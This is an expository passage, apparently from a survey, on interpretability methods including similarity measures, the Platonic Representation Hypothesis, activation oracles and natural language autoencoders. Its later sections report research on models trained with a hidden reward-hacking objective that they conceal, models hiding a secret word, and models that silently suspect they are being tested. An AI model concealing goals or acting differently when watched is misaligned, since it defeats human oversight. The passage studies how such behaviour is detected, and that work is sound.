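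The choice of data also matters in *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). The researchers averaged the activations of three chat models playing hundreds of characters, such as a ghost or a consultant. Between 4 and 19 components explained 70 percent of the variance among the characters, but the components of this "persona space" explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in ordinary chat responses. The first component ran from fantastical characters to roles that resemble the models' usual assistant. To test this, the researchers steered the models along a similar direction, the difference between the average assistant activation and the average for the other characters. Steering away from the assistant made the models more willing to identify as someone else. The researchers recommend using this difference rather than the first component in other models, because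 the first component may not always represent the same thing.

### Testing the discarded part

Interventions within a few dimensions usually leave the rest of the activation unchanged. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), for example, changed concepts in Llama 3.1 8B within 64 dimensions and preserved everything outside them. This method avoids the damage in Salfati's experiment. It can show that the chosen dimensions affect the behaviour, but the others might affect it too.

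One can test for this by holding the chosen dimensions fixed and swapping the rest between inputs. In the topic and flag example, the swap would change the answer whenever the two inputs had different flags. In a related test, Lampinen and colleagues removed the largest components and found that the hard property survived better than the easy one.

One can also run the network on only the reduced activations and compare its behaviour with the original's. The comparison should include unfamiliar inputs, as Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) show in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order, then used a method closely related to PCA to reduce the vectors that determine where an attention head attends. With four dimensions, the reduced model made almost the same predictions as the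 original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original still predicted almost perfectly, but the reduced model often disagreed with it.

Models trained on Java code showed a similar gap. Reducing one attention head, which seemed to copy words from earlier in the text, lowered agreement with the original model to 75 percent on repeated words in Java and to as little as 61 percent in other programming languages. Java code with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so not every change of input exposes the problem. These models were small, and the researchers reduced only one part at a time.

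In *Representation biases*, Lampinen and colleagues warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study the features that are easiest to detect. Intervention experiments don't remove this bias, because researchers usually use the same methods to choose what to intervene on. Giving every direction equal weight wouldn't help either, since most small components are noise. In their network with two yes/no outputs, for example, at most two dimensions of the last layer can affect the answers. Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting from a full description of what the network does and looking for behaviour that the known features don't explain. In that network, the large components could not account for the correct answers about the hard property, so a researcher would know that something was missing.

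## What similarity measures leave out

Researchers can also study how close activations are to one another, without asking what any single dimension represents. In a language model, the activation for "bread" might be close to those for "cake" and "flour" and far from the one for "tax". Similarity measures summarise these distances as a single number. That number can change a great deal without any change in the network's behaviour, and the behaviour can also change without affecting the number.

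### Content as a place among other states

In the 1980s the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed state-space semantics, which holds that a neural state gets its content from its position in the space of all the states the network could be in. On this view, a state represents orange because it lies between the states for red and yellow, and two states have similar contents if they are close together.

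Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that this cannot explain how two different networks can have the same content. We can compare positions only if the two spaces have the same dimensions. Suppose one network has 3 hidden units and another has 50. To match an axis in the first with an axis in the second, we would have to say that both represent, for example, brightness. But that assumes shared content, which the theory was supposed to explain.

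Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 that we can compare distances instead of positions. We give both networks the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlate the two lists. If the activations for three inputs are 1, 2 and 2.5 apart in one network and 10, 20 and 25 apart in the other, the correlation is perfect, however many units each network has. Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on the same categorisation task with different input encodings and numbers of hidden units, and found that the hidden states were arranged similarly.

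This answers the objection about dimensions, but the method also requires a way to match activations in one network to activations in the other. Suppose twelve colours lie evenly spaced around a circle. If every colour moves one place round, the distances between them stay the same, so we cannot use the distances alone to tell red from orange. Matching activations by their inputs solves this, but then content depends partly on the inputs, not on position alone.

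The reply also leaves open which relations matter. Townsend (2023) extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to evaluate Churchland's account and others like it, which hold that relations between representations correspond to relations between the things they represent. Distance is an awkward choice of relation because it is the same in both directions, while human judgements of similarity are not. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky found that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. Distance alone cannot reproduce this asymmetry. A defender of distances could say that the asymmetry arises when people make the comparison, perhaps because they give more weight to the features of the country named first. But then similarity of content depends on how a system uses its representations as well as on the distances between them.

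### Cosine similarity

The most common measure for comparing two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores the vectors' lengths but depends on the scale of each coordinate, which can be arbitrary.

Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, studied models that recommend items such as films. The model learns a vector for each user and each item, and predicts how much a user will like an item from the dot product of the two. In this example, we stretch the first coordinate of every item by 3 and shrink the first coordinate of every user to match:

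| | Item A | Item B | Cosine of A and B | User | User's scores for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | (3, 1) | 4 and 2 |
| Rescaled | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | 0.8 | (1, 1) | 4 and 2 |

The predictions are identical, but the items have gone from unrelated to very similar.

The way training penalises large numbers determines whether this freedom remains. If the penalty applies only to the combined effect of the two sets of vectors, both rows of the table are equally good solutions. Steck and colleagues show that when such a model has as many dimensions as items, one permitted scaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of exactly 0, while another gives quite different cosines. Penalising each set separately fixes the scale, but Steck and colleagues leave open whether that scale gives the best measure of similarity in meaning.

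*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) accepts the result but attributes it to the training objective. If a model must keep its vectors at length 1 during training, it can no longer rescale them freely, and 1 − cos(a, b) equals half the squared distance between the vectors. This is a good answer for models trained that way. Rescaling the finished vectors in the table to length 1 would not help, because the cosine already ignores length.

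Steck and colleagues prove their results only for linear models, but they expect similar or worse problems in deep ones. The residual stream can be rescaled in a similar way, since the weights that read it can undo any stretch. This is less of a problem when comparing dictionaries from two SAE training runs, because both describe the same activations on the same scale. Stretching the activations along some directions would still change the share of entries that pass a similarity cutoff such as 0.7.

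A few large coordinates can also dominate the cosine. The vectors (10, 1, 1) and (10, −1, −1) have a cosine of 0.96, although their second and third coordinates are opposite. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found coordinates like this in four language models. In two layers of XLNet, a single coordinate out of 768 accounted for more than 99 percent of the average cosine between random words. In the second-to-last layer of BERT, cosines computed without one coordinate explained only 5 percent of the variation in the original cosines.

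Timkey and van Schijndel then set each coordinate to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The coordinates that contributed most to the cosine were not the ones that most affected the predictions, though the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. A simple correction, subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, produced cosines that agreed better with human judgements of word similarity. This correction is also a choice of scale, because it gives every coordinate equal variance whether or not the model relies on them equally.

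### Comparing whole networks

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) extends Laakso and Cottrell's approach to brains as well as networks. A researcher shows the same inputs to two systems, measures how much each system's responses differ between the two inputs in every pair, and correlates the two sets of differences. For example, 100 pictures give 4,950 pairs.

RSA can give a high score to two systems that work differently. Suppose every round object in a set of pictures is red and every square one is blue. A network that responds only to shape and another that responds only to colour could then have identical patterns of distances. The difference would show only if the set included an object that broke the pattern, such as a blue ball. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism could explain why RSA studies disagree about how closely image networks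 resemble primate vision.

For comparing two networks, many researchers use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each dimension, and let Y be the same for the other network. After subtracting the mean of each column,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. We get the same number by calculating the dot product between every pair of inputs in each network and then taking the cosine between the two tables of dot products. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating either network's activations or multiplying them all by the same number makes no difference.

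A good similarity measure should match the corresponding layers of two networks that have the same architecture but different random starting weights. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) cites work by Kornblith and colleagues in which linear CKA did this reliably and several other measures did not.

CKA, like cosine similarity, depends on how coordinates are scaled relative to one another. Suppose a network's activations have 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and a copy of the network has one coordinate stretched tenfold and the weights applied to it shrunk by the same factor. The two networks compute the same function, but the CKA between them is 0.20, whereas an exact copy would score 1. Repeating a feature across many units has a similar effect to stretching it, and *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplication alone can bring linear CKA arbitrarily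 close to zero without changing the function. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that noise that doesn't affect the network's output also lowers the score between otherwise identical representations.

According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), Davari and colleagues showed how to raise or lower centered kernel alignment (CKA) at will without changing what a network does. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an extreme case in which two sets of activations start out identical. Moving the activation for a single input in one set can reduce the CKA between them to almost zero, while the classes remain as easy to separate as before.

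We can see why from the table of dot products. If one activation lies extremely far from the rest, its dot product with itself is much larger than every other entry, so the cosine between the tables depends almost entirely on that entry. With 1,000 activations spread evenly over 100 directions, moving one typical activation far enough brings CKA down to about 0.01. This matters even for language models that nobody has tampered with, because many of them produce enormous activations at the first token.

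### Function and similarity can come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how independent internal similarity can be of function in a two-layer linear network, which is simple enough to solve exactly. The first layer turns an input x into a hidden state h = W₁x, and the second turns that into the output W₂h. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes every hidden state from h to Qh but leaves the output the same.

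In one example, the network had to place items in a hierarchy of categories. Braun and colleagues found a perfect solution in which the hidden states formed the shape of an elephant. The distances between items had nothing to do with the hierarchy, so RSA would not reveal the task. Conversely, two networks can have identical hidden states but different second-layer weights, so that one outputs an item's category and the other its colour. All similarity scores between their hidden states would be perfect.

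Training may favour some of these possible solutions over others. Braun and colleagues prove that if the network uses the smallest weights that solve the task, the training data alone determine the similarities between hidden states. Networks that tolerate noise in their weights must also have similarities that reflect the task. Tolerating noise in the inputs, or generalising well, does not guarantee this. Simulations suggest that the same principles hold in nonlinear networks. So when two independently trained networks have similar hidden states, it may be because they share a pressure towards small or noise-tolerant weights as well as a task.

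### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes, based on similarity scores, that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. On this view, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a good enough model of either should recover the same structure.

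They give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations can solve many tasks than can solve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also prove a version of the claim for an idealised world. Some models learn by judging whether two observations a and b occurred near each other. With enough data, such a model learns vectors f(a) and f(b) for which

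f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability of seeing the two close together. If dogs appear near leashes eight times as often as chance would predict, the dot product is log 8 plus the constant. Now suppose every event has exactly one picture and one caption. Pictures and captions then have the same probabilities of occurring together, so a vision model and a language model learn the same similarities. Real pictures and captions do not correspond so neatly, and Huh and colleagues point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

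To test the hypothesis on real models, they used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the k = 10 others with the closest activations in a vision model, and for its caption the 10 closest in a language model. The score is the average overlap:

mutual nearest-neighbour score = average of (number of shared neighbours / k)

This score depends only on which activations are near which others, so moving one far away hardly affects it. It also doesn't require nearness to be mutual. Activation B can be the closest one to A even if many others are closer to B than A is, just as a village's nearest city may have many neighbours closer than the village.

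Better language models and more detailed captions both raised the match between language and vision models. Among 78 vision models, the ones that solved more tasks had more similar activations. But the highest score between vision and language in the main comparison was only 0.16, which means fewer than two out of ten neighbours were shared. Chance would give a score of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with most of the structure unexplained.

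"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that CKA, the measure tried first, showed only a very weak trend of alignment between models. One reason it gives for using nearest neighbours instead is that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That argument is reasonable, but it came after CKA had given a less favourable result, so independent tests were especially important.

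### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models get higher scores by chance. The first is width. When activations have many dimensions and there are few inputs, unrelated activations seem to match. For random activations with d dimensions in each network and n inputs, CKA comes out at roughly

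(d/n) / (1 + d/n)

With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.5 for networks with 1,024 dimensions and 0.8 for networks with 4,096. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level depends only on the number of neighbours, k, and the number of inputs, n.

Model depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 40 layers give 1,600, so the deeper pair will tend to have a higher best score even if all the similarity is due to chance.

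Gröger and colleagues correct for both at once. They shuffle the captions so that pictures and captions no longer correspond, and find the best score across all pairs of layers. After many shuffles, they take the value τ that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the original score is below τ. A CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

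Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the original study. Linear CKA's correlation with the language model's quality fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the corrected plots showed no systematic rise with model size. The nearest-neighbour score's correlation stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on distances or overall geometry, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

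Two later papers question the contrast between local and global similarity. If one model's distances were the squares of another's, both would rank all pairs of inputs in the same order of closeness. Their nearest neighbours would be identical, but their CKA could still be well below 1. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that models can share the order of all their distances and still fail a test based on CKA. A low CKA is therefore weak evidence that models differ in their overall arrangement of inputs. The paper adds that the contrast may also depend on taking the best score over layers before correcting it.

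*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested the overall arrangement without comparing distances. The researchers linked all 1,024 activations in each model into a minimum spanning tree, which connects every point using the smallest total length of links, and counted how many links two models shared. After the same correction for chance, all 204 model pairs shared significantly more links than expected, and larger models generally shared more. The researchers conclude that convergence is global as well as local.

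This is slightly overstated, because a minimum spanning tree is partly a local measure. It always includes the link from each point to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half the tree. The 0.97 correlation between the tree scores and the nearest-neighbour scores is therefore unsurprising.

Their results on distances are more informative. You and colleagues put the two models on a common scale, then gave each shared link less credit the more its length differed between them. When a mismatch of about 10 percent removed roughly two-thirds of a link's credit, the tree score fell to 35 percent of its original value and the nearest-neighbour score to 39 percent. A stricter requirement was bound to lower the scores, but it also weakened the tendency of larger models to agree more. Larger models seem to agree more about which things are related than about how closely they are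 related.

### Larger collections of pictures

In a set of 1,024 pictures, a picture's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. If the set contains only two cars, any reasonable model is likely to place each as the other's nearest neighbour. With a million pictures, a vision model might match a car with others photographed from the same angle, while a language model might match its caption with captions about the same make of car.

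Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection the neighbours came from. With 10 neighbours, the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pictures to 0.008 among 15 million. The lower score is still far above chance, but it means the models shared fewer than one neighbour in a hundred. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept much more of their agreement, so the larger collection alone does not explain the drop.

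When Koepke and colleagues instead let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, always taking the closest 1 percent, the score between vision and language stayed stable. Gröger and colleagues used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1 percent, so the "local" agreement that survived their correction covers fairly broad groups.

The tendency of better language models to match the vision model more closely held up only in part. On 1,024 pictures, recent language models with better scores on reasoning tests matched the vision model less closely than the original trend predicted. The trend partly continued when model quality was measured by text prediction and common sense. With a million pictures and 10 neighbours, it disappeared.

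More detailed captions did not close the gap either. Koepke and colleagues had Google's Gemini model write captions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of images sorted into classes. Agreement stopped improving between 100 and 250 words. CKA between vision and language models reached 83 to 92 percent of the level between different vision models, but RSA reached only 51 to 58 percent. CKA gives most weight to the few directions with the largest variance, which mostly separate broad categories, while their version of RSA ranks every pair of inputs. A researcher who reported only CKA would have concluded that vision and language models were nearly as alike as two vision models.

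### What the agreement is about

In the re-tests, models still agree on broad categories. Vision and language models group similar things together far more often than chance, even though they learned from different kinds of data. Models trained on the same kind of data also agree on much of the finer structure. The re-tests do not support the stronger claim that all models are approaching one representation with the same distances between items.

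Some of the similarity between models' representations may have little to do with the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters and found that their activations were most alike in the layers that process the input, before the model reaches an answer. The models were also most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. A comparison with untrained models suggested that part of the similarity came from shared architecture.

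Agreement between models also cannot settle what their states represent. Suppose two models respond to pictures of cows in the dark as they do to pictures of horses. Their activations for those pictures could match perfectly whether the shared state means "horse", in which case both are wrong, or "horse, or cow at night", in which case both are right. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) applies this difficulty, known as the disjunction problem, to the Platonic hypothesis and argues that the hypothesis needs a further criterion for what fixes content, perhaps based on what a system does with its representations.

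## Whether a written description of an activation is true

Probes, dictionaries and similarity scores all require a researcher to put an activation's content into words. Some researchers have trained language models to do this. The model receives an activation and describes it in English, for example "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". A sentence like this is easier to use than a list of dictionary entries, but it can be false even when it is fluent, and the model's training may do little to penalise false descriptions.

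### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about activations. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the target, the model under study. The researcher runs the target on a text and records some activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each one, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" If v is a recorded activation and h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder in an early layer, the software replaces h with

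h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

In effect, this steers the oracle with the target's activation, after rescaling it to the length of h.

The oracles were trained on about a million examples with known answers. They had to answer questions about a chat model's hidden instructions, give yes/no classifications of texts, and predict up to 20 tokens before or after the recorded activations.

The researchers then tested the oracles on information that was not in the text. In one test, the targets were 20 models that had learned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the targets had learned facts about 100 fictional people, and the text contained only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14 percent of questions correctly, compared with 5 percent without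 oracle training.

Most of these answers were still wrong, and an oracle often answers regardless, because it was never trained to express uncertainty. The question can also suggest the answer. An oracle asked whether the target represents the user as Russian may simply guess "yes". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer descriptions produced without a question. They also found that rewording a question could shift their oracles' scores by about 10 percent in either direction.

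### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, built theirs from two copies of the target. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor, a copy cut off at the layer the activation came from, reads the passages and outputs a vector. Training minimises

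L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation scaled to length 1, z is a description sampled from the verbaliser and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. As with sparse autoencoders, researchers report the result as an FVE, which is 1 minus the ratio of L to the error from always guessing the mean activation. If those errors are 0.15 and 0.5, the FVE is 0.7.

Plain copies of the target trained badly because the verbaliser had never received a middle-layer activation as input and wrote nonsense. For a warm start, the researchers cut off texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cutoff to predict what follows. They then trained the verbaliser to write Claude's answer from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the answer. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

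The next stage was reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors get higher rewards. If two descriptions have errors of 0.2 and 0.4, the update makes text like the first more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to map the new descriptions to their activations. This stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

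L does not reward descriptions for being true, or even for being readable English. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up. The warm start and a penalty for drifting from the initial writing style keep the text readable.

### Findings that other evidence supported

The best evidence for NLAs comes from using their descriptions to change a model's output. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the line break mentioned a rabbit, which suggests the model had already planned its rhyme. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They used the reconstructor to convert both versions to vectors, then steered the model at the line break with the difference between them. When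 the steering was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" as its rhyme and mostly used "mouse" or "house". Some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat", and the steering worked only about half the time.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering may simply have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the model usually gave an even number even though the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, which produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. The model's behaviour in this set-up was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language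 Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that the edited state affects the choice, but add that it could represent the task's instructions rather than a belief about reward.

NLAs also helped explain a bug. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended in a Russian reply, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the user mentioned vodka. When researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions kept referring to the language of the coming reply and rarely to other foreign languages. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples.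 This is good evidence for the descriptions, because the guess was specific and could easily have been wrong.

The auditing benchmark used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective. Its training data included documents about a fictional study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. Further training taught it to exploit most of these biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to conceal this. An AI agent then had to find the root cause of this behavior. Agents with an NLA could succeed without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not help. When agents could search only the early training documents, which included the fictional study, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing.

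The verbaliser in this test began as a copy of the altered model, so it may have recalled the study from its own weights. The activations must have made some difference, because NLAs trained at a later layer never mentioned reward models but did mention specific biases. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) provide cleaner evidence in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*. They also studied models trained to conceal a secret word, but used an NLA built for the original model, which had not learned the secret. The verbaliser recovered the word in most cases from the difference between the two models' activations.

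Anthropic also used NLAs to look for signs that a model suspected it was being tested but did not say so. Researchers cannot observe such a suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether a measure of it changed as expected. They took descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and a grader flagged the transcript if any description suggested the model thought it was in a test. The grader flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts. It flagged more than 5 percent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those the model never voiced suspicion. More realistic prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged. Steering the model towards the idea of being tested raised the rate, and steering it away lowered the rate.

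The researchers added the vector at every layer, including the one the verbaliser reads, so the steering result mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect this idea when it is present. As Šekrst and Geld argue, the other two comparisons could also be explained by a state that represents artificial wording or benchmark formatting, since it would change in the same way. So there is good evidence that some state differs between tests and real use, but much less evidence that this state is a belief about being tested.

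### Why false descriptions can score well

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also measured how often the Opus 4.6 descriptions were wrong about the text itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 split the descriptions into claims and compared each one with the text.

| Type of claim | Example | True (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Theme | The text is about records of Korea's Joseon dynasty | 64 |
| Entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28 |
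| Detail | The text contains a particular quotation | 24 |

Most claims about entities and details were false, though usually related to the subject. Training did not reduce the rate of false claims. On average, deleting a single true claim worsened the reconstruction most, followed by deleting a related false claim and then an unrelated one.

A false claim can therefore improve the score. For example, a description that names the wrong Joseon king still directs the reconstructor towards Korean history. Šekrst and Geld explain this by distinguishing between identifying an activation and explaining its role. Suppose a description mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. Those words alone may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If the claim about softening bad news were false, it would lower the score only if its wording moved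 the reconstruction further from the target.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites a more extreme case, in which Zhang and Turner trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One had the normal warm start. For another's warm start, they told Claude to write false statements related to each text. Claude then judged how many of the verbalisers' claims were plausible, meaning true of the text.

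| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after reinforcement learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start (%) | 21 | 0.08 |
| Plausible claims after reinforcement learning (%) | 7.6 | 0.7 |

Reinforcement learning almost closed the gap in reconstruction, but the normal NLA's descriptions still contained about ten times as many plausible claims. Those descriptions also became less plausible during training.

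Zhang and Turner suggest two reasons. First, a few true words may provide most of the information the reconstructor uses. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final paragraph of Claude's answers, which was about the last word, still reached an FVE of 0.67. Second, the false claims may follow a pattern. If Claude tends to describe baking recipes as texts about pottery, the reconstructor can learn that "pottery" means baking.

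Reinforcement learning removes some false statements. In another run, every warm-start summary ended with a call to destroy Carthage, and the verbaliser stopped writing this within 100 training steps. The sentence was the same for every activation, so it took up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims that vary with the text can help the reconstructor, so they can remain after training.

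These experiments used one small, old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number Anthropic used for the same model. The Opus 4.6 NLA made far more true claims, though the judges and their instructions were different. Better reconstruction cannot explain the difference, because the Opus NLA's FVE was only 0.61.

Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee true descriptions. Suppose a verbaliser swapped "Russian" and "French" in everything it wrote, and the reconstructor swapped them back. The reconstructions and the FVE would stay the same, but a reader would get the wrong language. Paraphrasing Anthropic's descriptions or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, which suggests that real NLAs don't use such a code much. Among the NLAs that training produces, the FVE could still be correlated with how often the descriptions are true.

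### True of the text, the activation or the computation

Checking a description against the text tests only one kind of truth. A claim can be:

- **true of the text**, if the text really is about Korean history;
- **true of the activation**, if the activation carries that information;
- **true of the computation**, if the network uses the information in the way the description states.

A claim can be true in one of these senses and false in another. In the language-switching case, nothing in the prompt showed that the user was Russian, but the model apparently represented the user that way. Checking the description against the text would count it as an error. The percentages for Opus 4.6 may therefore understate how well its descriptions match the activations, although most invented quotations are probably mistakes. A description can also be consistent with the text but false of the activation.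 A verbaliser is a full language model, so it could receive an activation that carries only "Dallas" and add "Texas" from its own knowledge. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges claims by whether they are true of the activation, and explicitly sets aside the model's later computation.

Denamganaï tested how much of the text a reader can recover from a description. For each of 96 conversations, a model wrote short true accounts and then up to eight false versions of each, changing one or two claims. A judge model read the NLA's description and picked an account. The score is the average share of false versions that the true account beats, with ties counting as half. Wording alone can give the true account away, so Denamganaï also gave the judge a description of a different conversation, and calculated

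gain = (score − mismatched score) / (1 − mismatched score)

For Qwen2.5-7B the two scores were 0.615 and 0.563, a gain of 12 percent. For Gemma 3 12B the gain was 26 percent. A judge that read the conversation itself gained almost 100 percent. The descriptions were much better for identifying the conversation, with a score of 0.857 for Qwen when the false options were accounts of other conversations. The verbaliser may not have caused all of the missing detail, since a linear probe on the same activations also gained little.

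Another of Denamganaï's experiments examined the models' computation as they answered multiple-choice questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. In some cases the hint changed the model's answer, and in others it named the answer the model would have given anyway. Establishing which happened requires a run without the hint. A linear probe on the activation distinguished the two cases with a score of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma on one set of questions, where 0.5 is chance. Yet none of the 1,095 descriptions mentioned a hint. The descriptions came only from the position just before the answer, so those from other positions might have mentioned it.

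In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence*, Sood found a similar gap with social pressure, such as telling a model that most people chose option C. On survey questions, a classifier trained on the words of the descriptions could predict the model's answer almost perfectly, but barely predict whether the pressure had changed it (about 0.6, where 0.5 is again chance). A probe on the activations reached 0.86 for one kind of pressure, but was only slightly better than the classifier for another. Predictions from the descriptions were much better on a second dataset, but it had only 32 distinct claims, so similar wording may have made the outcome easier to predict.

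Sood investigated why the descriptions left this out by adding a sentence to each one stating whether the pressure had changed the answer. A true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than a false one. If that holds generally, training doesn't reward the verbaliser for including the information, even when the activation contains it. An activation oracle might do better because a researcher can ask it about the hint directly. Denamganaï gave an oracle only a general instruction to describe the text, and the oracle did no better than the NLA.

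### Checking a single claim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to rely on themes and on claims that recur. When they ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. This check is easy, but neighbouring activations share much of their context, so the verbaliser could make the same mistake at each of them.

Agreement with a different method is stronger evidence. In one test, a rigged code tool gave Opus 4.6 the answer 492 to a sum whose correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each dictionary feature contributes to an output, supported this. Features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem, and they influenced the final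 answer more than the tool's result did. The graph shares the dictionary's weaknesses, but those are unlikely to produce the same error as the verbaliser.

Researchers often use a language model to read large numbers of descriptions, and its readings also need checking. Sood planted a unique word in every description of a case where pressure had changed the answer, then asked a judge model to pick that description from a pair. The judge could have scored perfectly by noticing the word, but it was right only 43 percent of the time for one NLA and 70.5 percent for the other. When such a judge finds no sign of influence in a description, it may have missed one. Denamganaï's judges passed a similar check.

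Causal edits are the most direct check on a claim about computation. Šekrst and Geld propose editing only the part of a description that explains what the state does. If the reconstruction hardly changes, a high FVE does not support that part. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the explanation predicts. Even if it does, the model may not normally use the direction that way, as with other steering.

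Checking a description is hardest for claims like "the model believes this is a test", because several different states could lead to the same change in behaviour. A better experiment would distinguish between those states. For example, researchers could format a genuine request like an exam question and give the model good evidence that it is genuine. A state that represents exam formatting should still be active, while a belief about being tested should be weaker.

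## The case that models can report on their own internal states

Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders use a second, specially trained model to describe an activation. Researchers can also question the model that produced the activation. Chat models readily answer questions about what they are thinking, but they learned to write from human text that is full of such answers. A convincing reply may therefore be a confabulation, a fluent report that is not based on the state it describes. To tell real reports from confabulations, researchers at Anthropic changed a model's activations and checked whether its answers changed to match.

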